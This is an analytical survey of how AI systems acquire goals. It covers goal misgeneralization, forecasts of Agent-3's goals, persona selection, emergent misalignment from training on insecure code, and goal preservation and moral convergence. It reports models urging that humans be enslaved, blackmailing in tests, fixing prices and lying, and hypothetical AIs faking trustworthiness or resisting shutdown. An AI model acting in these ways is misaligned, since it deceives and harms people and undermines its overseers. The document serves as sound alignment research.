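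An agent can learn to treat a means to reward as an end. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so keys were valuable. In the test, keys outnumbered chests two to one, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though it had no use for the extras. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies like this instead of the intended goal when the proxies are simpler to learn or offer more frequent success. They draw a comparison with humans, whom evolution selected for having descendants but who mostly care about things like food and love.

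### The mouse had more than one goal

The story of the mouse that ignores cheese is slightly oversimplified. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network from the same project that was trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. In tests on about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, the network reached the cheese about 71% of the time.

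Predictions of the mouse's choice based on three distances in the maze were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". When the cheese was closer in a straight line, the mouse was more likely to go to it, even if the path through the maze was no shorter.

Mini and colleagues also found traces of the cheese goal inside the network. At one stage of its processing, the network has 128 channels, and 11 of them track where the cheese is. By changing a single number out of 32,768, the researchers could often send the mouse to a place they had chosen. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network probably has other mechanisms for seeking cheese.

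Kokotajlo summarizes the learned goal as going to the corner and, once there, getting the cheese. But the mouse often goes to cheese far from the corner, which doesn't fit that rule. The network seems to have had at least two goals, with the situation determining which one it pursued. If no single, simple goal describes such a small network, forecasts that a superintelligence will have one need some support.

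### Six guesses about one future system

*AI Goals Forecast* considers a much more capable system called Agent-3, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues invented for a scenario about the near future. Agent-3 is a language-based agent that does the work of human research engineers ten times as fast. Its developers spend about 95% of their research effort and experimental computing on making it more capable. Other AI systems score some of its work using the Spec, a written description of how it should behave. Kokotajlo describes six kinds of goal that this training might produce.

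Agent-3 might adopt the Spec, since its developers want that and the text is part of its training. But the systems that score Agent-3 will make mistakes. If an undetected lie scores better than an honest admission of failure, training will weaken Agent-3's honesty, even if the Spec requires it to be honest.

The AI might instead adopt its developers' intentions, even where these conflict with the Spec they wrote. Like every long legal code, the Spec would have consequences its drafters didn't foresee, and an AI this capable could usually tell what they had meant. Kokotajlo replies that hundreds of employees will have different intentions, and that intentions influence training only through the Spec and the scoring.

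He gives more weight to a distorted version of one or the other. Suppose the Spec tells Agent-3 to act in humanity's best interests, and it concludes that humanity would be better off if AI progressed more slowly. If it stops work to complain, it finishes fewer tasks and scores worse. Training therefore favours a system that finds reasons to think its daily work is good for humanity. The system would still sincerely accept the Spec in some sense. However, a system whose goals have drifted might stop thinking in terms of the Spec at all, which counts against this hypothesis.

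Reward itself could become the goal, or, in a milder form, Agent-3 could aim to do whatever would have scored well, even when nobody is scoring. If Agent-3 cares about something else, it may sometimes score lower than it would if it cared only about its score, and training would correct the difference each time. But these occasions may be too rare to matter in a finite amount of training. Human brains also learn from reward, yet most people don't devote their lives to stimulating their own reward systems, although drug addicts come close. Developers could also look for this goal by offering a high score for something the Spec plainly forbids.

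Agent-3 might acquire proxies like the mouse's corner. If its early training included thousands of computer games, it might come to value a rising score and be distracted by a counter added to its office software. Convergent instrumental goals could also become final goals. At first, the system works out each time that gathering resources will help with its task. This reasoning takes effort, and skipping it rarely lowers the reward, so training gradually removes it until the system gathers resources for their own sake. Kokotajlo points out, however, that the goals in the Spec also correlate with high reward, so someone who expects proxies must explain why training wouldn't produce those goals instead.

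His last category covers everything else. An AI might take its goals from science fiction about AI, or reason its way to an ideology as some people do. Nearly all possible goals are in this category, but it is hard to explain plausibly how training would lead to any particular one.

### Mixtures and probabilities

These goals can combine. In what Kokotajlo calls a weighted compromise, the agent cares about two things at once and trades them off, like someone who gives 10% of their income to charity and spends the rest on their family. In an if-else compromise, the agent pursues different goals in different circumstances. He imagines a company that maximizes profit but would stop its work to help if a disaster happened outside its offices. Under a weighted compromise, the company would already be donating to disaster relief elsewhere.

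An if-else compromise is harder to notice, because an agent can pursue one goal in every situation its developers test and a different goal in a situation they don't.

Kokotajlo and two colleagues, listed as Thomas and Eli, estimated how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour.

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Thomas | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
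| Developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies and convergent goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other goals | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| If-else compromise | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Weighted compromise | 40% | 90% | 80% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because several kinds of goal can be prominent at once. The first six rows total 260% for Kokotajlo and 250% for each of the others, so he expects 2.6 of these kinds of goal to be prominent on average, and they expect 2.5. The forecasters disagree more about which kinds those will be. Kokotajlo's probability that reward will be prominent is ten times Thomas's, and Eli's probability for the Spec is eight times Thomas's.

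The three men work together, have the same hypothetical system in mind and know the same arguments, so people with less in common might disagree even more. They describe themselves as extremely uncertain and say they forced themselves to guess. The table is good evidence that informed people can interpret the same considerations very differently, but it is a poor guide to the goals any real system will have.

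Kokotajlo uses "goal" broadly enough to include principles, such as honesty, that concern how an agent acts rather than what it brings about. This distinction could matter more than which row of the table is right. An agent with a slightly mistaken principle of honesty might occasionally mislead people, but the principle gives it no reason to seek control over anything. A slightly mistaken goal for the world as a whole might well give it such a reason.

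### Characters learned from text

The mouse's network began with random settings and learned only from mazes. Language models first learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing, in what is called pre-training. Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all of Anthropic, argue that this history strongly affects what sort of agent results.

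To predict how a story or an online argument continues, a model has to represent what the people in it believe and want. Marks and colleagues think pre-training therefore teaches a model to simulate a vast range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional heroes and villains, and robots. Post-training then picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, training makes the Assistant more like a character who would give the rewarded answers, so we should ask what sort of character that is.

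If they are right, the likely goals of an AI built this way are concentrated in the part of the space of possible minds that human authors have written about, which includes some very unpleasant characters. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds that the Assistant may be assembled from fragments of many speakers, so it could have a combination of values that nobody intended and no single person ever had.

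Some of the evidence comes from odd behaviour. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Post-training probably did not reward either response, but a human character would naturally write such things.

Marks and colleagues also started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model finished the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded an interest in paperclips, and suggest that the model chose a typical secret goal for an AI in a story. The opening words already implied that a secret goal existed, so the completion isn't evidence that Claude was hiding anything. But paperclips, Bostrom's example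 of an arbitrary goal, are no longer quite arbitrary for a model trained on text about that example.

Other evidence comes from models' internal activity. Researchers can find directions in this activity that correspond to traits such as being evil or flattering people, and can strengthen or weaken a trait by adjusting the activity along its direction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that such directions were already present after 0.22% of the pre-training of the model OLMo-3, and that most of their effect survived post-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotions are as easy to detect in models' internal activity before post-training as afterwards. Both results fit the idea that post-training reuses characters the model has already learned, but a model could reuse traits and emotions while acquiring new goals. Marks and colleagues also caution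 that researchers may recognize the reused parts more easily than anything learned from scratch.

### From insecure code to enslaving humanity

Some surprising evidence comes from experiments that trained a model on a narrow task. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a result the team first reported in 2025. They gave GPT-4o additional training on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with a reply that contained insecure code and didn't warn the user.

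The retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks. Its behavior also changed outside programming. It wrote that AI should enslave humans and suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

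In control experiments, models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests. The most informative control used the same insecure code, but the users in the data had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Those models didn't change in this way either. Because the code was identical, Betley and colleagues suspect that the change depends on the intention the replies seem to reveal.

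The persona selection model explains this as a change in the probabilities a language model assigns to the different characters the Assistant might be. Suppose these probabilities start at 98% for a competent professional, 1% for a careless character and 1% for a malicious one, and that these characters would answer an ordinary request with insecure code 1%, 50% and 80% of the time, respectively. After two insecure answers, the probabilities are about 1%, 28% and 71%. If the user had asked for insecure code, and all three characters were equally willing to provide it, the probabilities wouldn't change.

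The calculation correctly predicts the direction of the change but overestimates its size. It makes the malicious character practically certain after 6,000 examples, but four-fifths of GPT-4o's answers were not misaligned. Marks and colleagues also think the claim that post-training only updates probabilities in this way is somewhat too strong.

Other teams have found the same effect with different data. Betley and colleagues cite a team that trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations for extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that incorrect advice in several fields affected GPT-4o more than insecure code did, and that subtly wrong advice had a slightly greater effect than absurd advice. According to Marks and colleagues, that paper's team found that one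 pattern of activity inside the model, which they named the "toxic persona", most strongly controlled the misaligned behaviour. The same pattern responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) interprets the effect differently, as narrow training weakening the model's earlier safety training. This may be part of the explanation, but Betley and colleagues found the effect in a model that had only been pre-trained and so had no safety training to lose. The same model didn't become misaligned in the same way when it was trained on secure code.

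### What lies close to what

These results give distance between minds a practical meaning. We can call two regions close if a small amount of training moves a model from one to the other. An assistant that secretly sabotages code is then close to one that praises tyranny, although the two behaviours have little in common. An assistant that writes the same insecure code because the user asked for it is much further from both. We might predict this grouping by thinking about the assistants' characters, but not from Kolmogorov complexity.

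If good traits are connected as bad ones seem to be, developers may get many of them by training a few. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AI to the training data for this reason, and they cite a study in which more descriptions of well-behaved AI in pre-training led to better behaviour afterwards. But training on a few thousand careless examples might also undo these improvements.

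The new behaviour also depends on the prompt. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers more often when Betley and colleagues asked it to answer in the form of computer code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide the problem, leaving a model that behaves well on ordinary questions but badly on questions resembling the data that made it misaligned. This is close to an if-else compromise, which all three of Kokotajlo's forecasters thought at least 80% likely for Agent-3.

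Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at any goal, which makes it different from acquiring a bad goal. The retrained GPT-4o outputs claims that AI should rule, but it shows no sign of working towards that across conversations, as a schemer would. The 20% rate comes from questions the researchers selected, so it doesn't measure how often the model would misbehave in everyday use.

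### Is there anything behind the character?

Even if the Assistant is a character, something else in the model might have goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the model is like a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, that has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other end, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no goals. In between, a simple mechanism might choose which character to present. If training rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, for example, the mechanism could learn to switch characters whenever a user seemed bored. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters cared about it.

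Heylighen's view is close to the operating system end. He argues that living things have goals because they must maintain themselves or die, whereas language models produce text for people and take their goals from prompts.

One of Marks and colleagues' experiments does not fit easily with the simplest version of this view. They wrote a message in which a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it will get a harmless probability problem if a coin lands heads, and a request for help poisoning a city's water if the coin lands tails. They cut the message off just before the result and let the model continue the user's text. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many pairs of tasks, it tended to predict the result that led to the task it preferred. Before post-training, the same model gave heads and tails roughly equal chances.

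The model was writing the user's words here, so the Assistant's preferences may have spread beyond the Assistant. A general reluctance to write text that leads towards harmful content could produce much the same result, and the experiment gives no evidence of a goal that lasts beyond the next few words.

Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their model is. They acknowledge that goals can arise without any characters to draw on, since networks have learned superhuman chess and Go from random settings without human examples. They give two reasons to expect characters to remain important. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities that a model already has, and reusing a character is easier than building a new agent from nothing. The first reason gets weaker as developers do more post-training. Developers did much more of it in 2025, and Marks and colleagues had the impression that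 their model predicted behaviour no less well, but they didn't measure this.

### Understanding a value and having it

Thorstad expects broad training to prevent the worst mistakes. An agent that has only seen keys and chests may well hoard keys, but a system that has learned from text on nearly every subject can explain why that would be foolish. He also cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who stressed in 2023 that language models understand morality well and are therefore much less prone to exploit a badly worded instruction. Older systems lacked this understanding. For example, one agent was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, so it put a bucket over its head.

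A machine that understands what people mean is unlikely to misread their requests. But Kokotajlo points out that Agent-3 might understand human intentions without adopting them.

GPT-4o gave Thorstad sound moral reasons for refusing to infect people with tumours. The same model began recommending murder after being trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Those examples contained no arguments about ethics, so the model probably still had the knowledge that murder is wrong but no longer acted on it.

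The coin experiment also qualifies Thorstad's claim about breadth. Training on thousands of varied levels made no difference until some of them had the coin in a different place. Training on all of human knowledge will separate wanting to help people from wanting to hoard keys, but to separate it from wanting to seem helpful, developers need situations in which the two motives lead to different behaviour and a way of scoring that distinguishes them. Such scoring becomes harder as the systems become better than their judges at the work.

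### What a developer reports

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment its developer, Anthropic, assessed during training. The assessment revealed several problems, including a willingness to blackmail people in fictional dilemmas.

Anthropic's later assessments cover more than behavior. According to Marks and colleagues, its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks the tasks the model prefers and dislikes, and the company's pre-release checks include monitoring the model's internal activity for traits such as deception. Anthropic, which sells the model, also chooses the tests and interprets the results.

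Marks and colleagues also describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to maximize a business's profit. It agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. This behavior could reflect obedience to the instructions, a loosened idea of honesty, a habit of doing whatever scores well, or a good imitation of a ruthless executive. These explanations belong to four rows of Kokotajlo's table and lead to different predictions about what the model would do if it owned the business.

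## Whether a superintelligence would keep its goals or converge on morality

A system's goal may change after training as it studies philosophy, redesigns itself and bargains with rivals. Armstrong's defence of the orthogonality thesis does not address this, because it concerns which agents could exist, not how their goals would change over time.

Häggström pictures an agent's goal as a point that can move through the space of possible goals. We can write f(g) for the goal that an agent with goal g would have after its next round of reflection and self-modification. A resting point is a goal for which f(g) = g, so an agent that reaches it stays there. If almost every goal is a resting point, an agent will probably keep the goal that training gave it. If there are only a few resting points, agents that start with very different goals may end up with the same one. If there is only one and every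 path leads to it, the starting goal makes no difference in the long run. There may be none, in which case goals would keep changing forever.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

A superintelligent paperclip maximizer might wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Häggström points out that it needs some standard for comparing the two, and its standard is still the number of paperclips. It would therefore normally reject preserving ecosystems, just as it would reject maximizing staples, because either change would lead to fewer paperclips. An ecosystem preserver would likewise refuse to become a paperclip maximizer, so by this argument a superintelligence would keep nearly any goal it already had.

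The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips by some deeper measure. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. Miller and colleagues treat wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own record of success, in the same way. They say we were wrong about the agent's goal, which was to get a high reading.

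This reply makes goal protection true partly by definition. If an agent that drops a goal on reflection never really had it, no example could count against the argument. But then we also can't use the argument to predict whether a real system will still be making paperclips next year, because that depends on whether its goals are rigid enough to survive reflection.

People often don't keep their final goals. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. Häggström thinks we are flexible because we are confused about what our final goals are, if we have any. His closest human match for a maximizer is a drug addict who robs his poor old mother to buy heroin. A system that learned from human writing might have acquired some of our confusion about goals.

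*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* considers Wolfhart Totschnig's idea of a fully autonomous AI, which could choose its own final goals. It objects that there is no widely agreed mechanism by which a utility maximizer would derive a new final utility function. This is a problem for anyone who wants to program such a machine, but further training can change a trained network's goals even if the network has no mechanism for choosing them.

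### Bostrom's exceptions

Goal-content integrity, as Bostrom calls the protection of final goals, has exceptions, and he describes four kinds.

Social signalling is one reason an agent might change its final goals. If others can see its goals, it may get better treatment by changing them. For example, an agent that nobody trusts to keep a bargain might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let its partners verify the change. Others may also have preferences about what the agent wants, which gives it a reason to change its goals to please or annoy them. An agent can also have preferences about its own goals. For example, it might want to become motivated by compassion.

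The last exception arises when storing part of a utility function uses more resources than that part is worth. Suppose part of a paperclip maximizer's utility function covers what to do if it meets aliens who collect paperclips. Storing that part uses resources that could make ten paperclips. The part has a one in a million chance of ever making a difference, and if it did, it would be worth 1,000 paperclips. Its expected benefit is therefore a thousandth of a paperclip, so the agent should delete it.

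In all four cases the agent's present goals favour the change, so the exceptions follow from the same reasoning as the rule. Some apparent changes of goal are only changes in behaviour. Miller and colleagues mention an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false, and that starts behaving differently when it finds a proof.

### Rewriting a goal to win trust

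Miller and colleagues base their counterexample to the orthogonality thesis on social signalling. An AI promises to reward a woman, Alice, if she treats it nicely. They give no figures, but nice treatment might be worth 100 paperclips to the AI, mean treatment 20, and the reward might use up 30. Once Alice has been nice, rewarding her would only waste 30 paperclips, so the AI won't do it. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the AI gets 20 paperclips.

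The AI could instead first rewrite its utility function so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 50 paperclips, and let Alice see the change. It would then prefer to pay her, so she would be nice, and it would end up with 70 paperclips. That is 50 more than if it had kept caring only about paperclips, so the change is an improvement even by its original standard.

Miller and colleagues argue that concern for its reputation would do less to keep an agent honest if the agent could rewrite itself. If it cheated Alice, it could rewrite itself afterwards to regain people's trust, so it would have less to lose.

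They also tell a story in which such changes accumulate. A paperclip maximizer reaches human-level intelligence and realizes that its programmers will probably switch it off, so it gives their desires the same weight as paperclips. Outsiders would still have reason to fear it, so it divides its concern equally among paperclips, its programmers and the flourishing of humanity. It makes its code easier to read so people can tell the change is real, and gives itself an enormous aversion to giving in to blackmail.

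By the time the AI is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. It searches itself for anything its earlier self might have hidden to restore the old goal. Much later, it meets thousands of rival AIs from other civilizations. Competition forces all the survivors towards almost the same utility function, in which paperclips have only a small weight.

In this account, the number of stable goals depends on the other agents an AI faces. An AI far more powerful than everyone else has no need to impress anyone and can keep nearly any goal. An AI that deals with a few powerful agents would probably modify its goal somewhat. Among thousands of closely matched rivals, there might be only one stable goal or a small cluster of them. Miller and colleagues accept that we could treat these goal changes as exceptions to goal protection, but they prefer to call them violations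 of the orthogonality thesis because an AI's choice to change its goal usually depends on how intelligent it is.

The argument assumes that other agents can see at least part of the AI's utility function. Nobody can yet read a large network's goals reliably, and an AI that could fake the change would get Alice's goodwill while keeping its old goal. The story allows for this, since its AIs work on seeming trustworthy "falsely or not". The goal that wins the competition is also just whichever one best helps its owner survive among the others, so it has no special connection with morality.

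Häggström has a cruder example, in which a more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip the kidnapper finds. If it obeys, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximizer calculates that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Häggström says the threat works on an agent that follows either of the two classical theories of rational choice. It seems not to work on one that follows functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial theory that is partly meant to protect agents from blackmail.

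### The timing problem

All of these exceptions assume that an agent needs a special reason to give up a goal. Southan, Ward and Semler deny this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025). They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Philosophers usually call means-rationality instrumental rationality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines it in nearly the same words. The instrumental convergence thesis assumes only that an agent is means-rational.

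An agent violates means-rationality if it has a goal and doesn't take the means that the goal requires. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent that abandons its goal doesn't violate means-rationality at any time. Before it abandons the goal, it hasn't yet failed to achieve it. Afterwards, it may fail to do what the goal would have required, but it no longer has the goal.

A critic in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replies with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, a job that takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish, but she decides not to press it. The critic says this decision is irrational when she makes it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is refusing a necessary means to that.

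Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They hold that means-rationality allows an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal, as long as it won't have the goal when the failure comes. The critic answers that Marian is irrational because she neglects a necessary means, which she does on the first day. On this view, failure itself doesn't make an agent irrational, since people can fail through bad luck.

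The critic is right if Marian's goal is for the wall to be blue on Wednesday, whether or not she still cares by then. Southan and colleagues are right if her goal only requires her to work on the wall for as long as she has the goal. Another participant in the discussion made a similar point, that the paper imagines a goal without a desire behind it.

Other participants describe the disagreement mathematically. Let sₜ be the state of the world at time t, V₀ the agent's present values and Vₜ the values it will have at time t. An agent that maximizes the expected total of V₀(sₜ) over time judges the whole future by its present values, so it protects them. An agent that maximizes the expected total of Vₜ(sₜ) would want to give itself goals that are easy to satisfy.

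For example, an agent that makes 10 paperclips a day for ten days could switch, at the end of the first day, to a goal that simply existing satisfies to a value of 1,000 a day. What it should do depends on how it judges the future:

| What the agent counts | If it keeps its goal | If it switches |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips, by its present goal | 100 | 10 |
| Satisfaction of whichever goal it has that day | 100 | 9,010 |
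| Times it neglects a goal it still has | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is closest to Southan's position, though he says his argument isn't about any particular utility function. He accepts that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it. He claims only that an agent that gives up a goal needn't be making a mistake, and doesn't predict that agents will do so.

Southan also finds it plausible that people will build AIs that judge the future by their own present values, since people roughly do this themselves and current AIs seem to as well. But this argument for goal protection depends on what sort of AI people build, while Omohundro and Bostrom wanted an argument that would apply to nearly any superintelligence, however alien.

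A recurring example in the discussion is Gandhi, who would resist a change that made him want to murder people. Southan points out that Gandhi could have a moral reason to resist, because he believes murder is wrong. Anyone who argues from means-rationality alone can't use that reason, so Gandhi's example doesn't show that a paperclip maximizer would also resist.

### When a goal's concepts stop fitting the world

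An agent's goal can also change because the agent learns that the world doesn't contain what the goal refers to. In a 2011 paper that Bostrom cites, Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of basic things and properties in its model of the world.

In the 1780s many scientists believed that heat was a weightless fluid called caloric. Imagine an AI from that time whose goal is to have as much caloric as possible in a certain warehouse. It studies physics to pursue this goal better and discovers that heat is the motion of molecules and that caloric doesn't exist.

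The AI could conclude that no possible future contains caloric, so nothing it does matters. It could decide that caloric was really thermal energy, and fill the warehouse with warm water. Or it could decide that caloric was really temperature, and heat a speck of gas to millions of degrees. The last two interpretations lead to different results because thermal energy and temperature are different quantities. A tank of lukewarm water contains far more thermal energy than a red-hot nail, even though the nail is hotter.

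The usual argument for goal protection can't settle which translation the AI would choose, because the AI would judge each one by its present goal, and they would all score zero.

De Blanc considered simple agents whose models of the world have a finite number of states. His method matches the states of the old model with those of the new one so that actions have effects as similar as possible in both. The agent then carries its utilities across. In the warehouse, this method would probably favour thermal energy, because a hot object loses as much energy as a cold one gains from it, and people thought caloric behaved the same way. But if the AI's makers had wanted caloric to keep their workers warm, they would have preferred a comfortable temperature.

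Human values might be no easier to carry over to new concepts. "Don't kill people" is fairly clear as long as each person has one brain, but if a computer were running two identical copies of somebody, it is much less clear whether deleting one would kill anyone. An AI could agree with people about killing in every situation that arose in training and still apply the idea to new situations in a way they would hate. Each deep discovery might raise the problem again, so even an agent that never wanted to change its goal might not keep the same one.

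### What moral convergence requires

Many people hope that all superintelligences would end up with the same goals, and that those goals would be good. For every superintelligence to converge on morality by reasoning, at least three things must be true: moral truths exist, every superintelligence finds them, and finding them motivates it strongly enough to override its other goals.

**There are moral truths.** One argument for this draws an analogy between what we ought to do and what we ought to believe. Someone who ignores overwhelming evidence believes something she ought not to, and this doesn't seem to be a matter of taste. If there can be truths about what we ought to believe, it is harder to dismiss truths about what we ought to do just because no instrument can detect them. Sceptics reply that evolution gave us our moral feelings because they helped our ancestors reproduce, whether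 or not they were true. But evolution also gave us a general ability to reason, which we have used to discover a lot of mathematics that doesn't help us reproduce.

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from agency itself. Any agent needs freedom and well-being to achieve its purposes, so he argued that it must claim a right to them. Its only basis for the claim is that it is an agent, so to be consistent it must grant the same right to every other agent. Armstrong reports that András Kornai takes this as a starting point for thinking about the morality of AI. The argument is attractive because it would apply to a paperclip maximizer as much as to a person. Its weak step is from needing something to claiming a right to it, since a paperclip maximizer could defend its freedom by force without thinking that others ought to respect it.

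Armstrong mostly avoids the debate about whether moral truths exist, because philosophers disagree about what that claim means and no experiment can currently settle it. Bostrom doesn't need to deny that moral truths exist either, and his doubts are about later steps in the argument that a superintelligence would converge on morality.

**A superintelligence would find any moral truths.** Häggström agrees that a superintelligence would by definition surpass people in ethics, so it should be a better moral philosopher than any human. It would be strange if general reasoning that worked for physics, law and history failed for ethics.

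Bostrom replies that a superb planner might lack the faculty for grasping moral facts. This reply is weaker if the machine excels at everything people do, not only at planning. But he also notes that even a superintelligence needn't be fully rational in every domain.

Goal protection is a more serious obstacle to convergence on morality. If a paperclip maximizer expected that studying ethics would make it stop caring about paperclips, it would have a reason not to study ethics, or to make its goal unchangeable first. It would still need to know people's moral beliefs to predict their behaviour, but it could learn those without asking whether they were true. Even if an agent eventually discovered the moral truth, it might have used up the Earth's resources by then.

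Armstrong's survey of famous scientists is some evidence that intelligent humans don't converge on the same morality. Einstein and Darwin were humanitarian, Newton was vindictive, and Armstrong includes Philipp Lenard and Ted Kaczynski among his examples of evil. But most of these people applied their intelligence to science, so the survey gives little evidence of what they would have concluded if they had worked as hard on ethics.

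Some philosophers think that anyone who sincerely judges an action wrong must have at least some motivation to avoid it, because someone who says "I know it's wrong to torture him, but I don't see what that has to do with what I should do" seems not to have understood the word "wrong". Even if they are right, a superintelligence that recognized moral truths could have a stronger desire that overrode this motivation, as Bostrom points out.

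The philosopher Steve Petersen makes a more ambitious argument in his 2017 paper "Superintelligence as Superethical". He starts from the premise that a superintelligence with complex goals would have to learn what those goals are, so it couldn't simply measure every proposal against a known standard, as Häggström's paperclip maximizer does. It would have to reason about its goals and make them fit together. It would also see that no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's. Its later versions may be as different from it as other agents are, yet it has to take their goals into account when it plans. Petersen argues that the same reasoning could extend to everyone's goals, and so be ethical.

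His first step is a good answer to Häggström's mechanism, which only works if the agent already knows what it wants. His extension of the argument to other agents is less convincing. The boundary between agents may be vague and still leave clear cases on either side, just as noon is clearly day and midnight is clearly night. Bostrom suggests that when software agents can copy and redesign themselves, we might tell them apart by their final values rather than by their bodies or memories. An agent that thought of itself this way would care about a copy that shared its goals, but this would give it no reason to care about a human who didn't.

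*Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* gives an account of moral reasoning that leaves even less room for convergence. On this account, people reason about ethics by weighing some of their desires against others, and these desires ultimately come from innate instincts, many of them social. Reasoning can't create a completely new desire. If someone told you it was ethical to buy bananas and paint them purple, you would want to know why, and presumably no answer would motivate you unless it appealed to something you already cared about. A paperclip maximizer has no social instincts, so a moral argument could not appeal to them.

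Armstrong illustrates the same difficulty with a cruise missile. Nobody expects its trigger to refuse to detonate because people will die, and he asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave any differently. If it would, defenders of convergence need to explain how, at some level of intelligence between the two bombs, understanding what an explosion does to people turns into caring about it.

A weaker kind of convergence is more plausible. Armstrong mentions Mark Waser's claim that certain moralities are attractors, meaning that any AI that starts with certain mild constraints will tend towards them. An AI that has learned human concerns from human writing might satisfy such constraints even if a paperclip maximizer wouldn't. Convergence would then still depend on the AI's starting point, and so on what its training produces.

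### True morality and what people want

A superintelligence that discovered the moral truth and acted on it might still do things that hardly anyone wants. If the truth were that we should create as much pleasure as possible, human bodies would probably be an inefficient use of matter. In his 2014 book, Bostrom considers a superintelligence that reaches this conclusion and converts everything within reach, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure. If Gewirth were right instead, a superintelligence would respect people's freedom and well-being, which most of us would much prefer.

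Less extreme moral truths could also be unwelcome. A superintelligence might conclude that people must stop eating meat or give most of their wealth to strangers. Since we don't know which moral theory is true, we can't know in advance how much of what we value a superintelligence that followed it would protect. And if a superintelligence told us that morality required our extinction, we would have no reliable way to tell whether it was right.

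## Whether behaviour can show what an agent's goals are

Inverse reinforcement learning is a formal way to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, by working back to a reward function that would explain what it does. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that a constant reward would explain any behaviour. If every action in every state earns the same reward, such as zero, an agent collects the same total whatever it does, so every policy is optimal.

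Some ambiguity about an agent's reward function is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Observers can remove some of the rest by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. But real agents make mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that if we assume nothing about how rational an agent is, even complete knowledge of its behaviour rules out no reward function.

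### One robot, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns R into a policy π, so the planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) explains the behaviour if p(R) = π, but an observer sees only π.

Suppose a greenhouse robot waters dry plants and leaves wet ones alone, and we somehow know that it always will. Let R be 1 for watering a dry plant or leaving a wet one, and −1 for doing the opposite. At least three explanations fit:

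| Explanation | Reward for watering a dry plant | Reward for leaving it dry | How the robot chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | −1 | Takes the highest reward |
| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 1 | Takes the lowest reward |
| Rule-follower, with no reward | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed rule |

All three robots water a dry plant and leave a wet one alone. For any agent, reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged. The rule-follower's planner ignores rewards, so the robot would behave the same with any other reward function, such as one for playing the violin.

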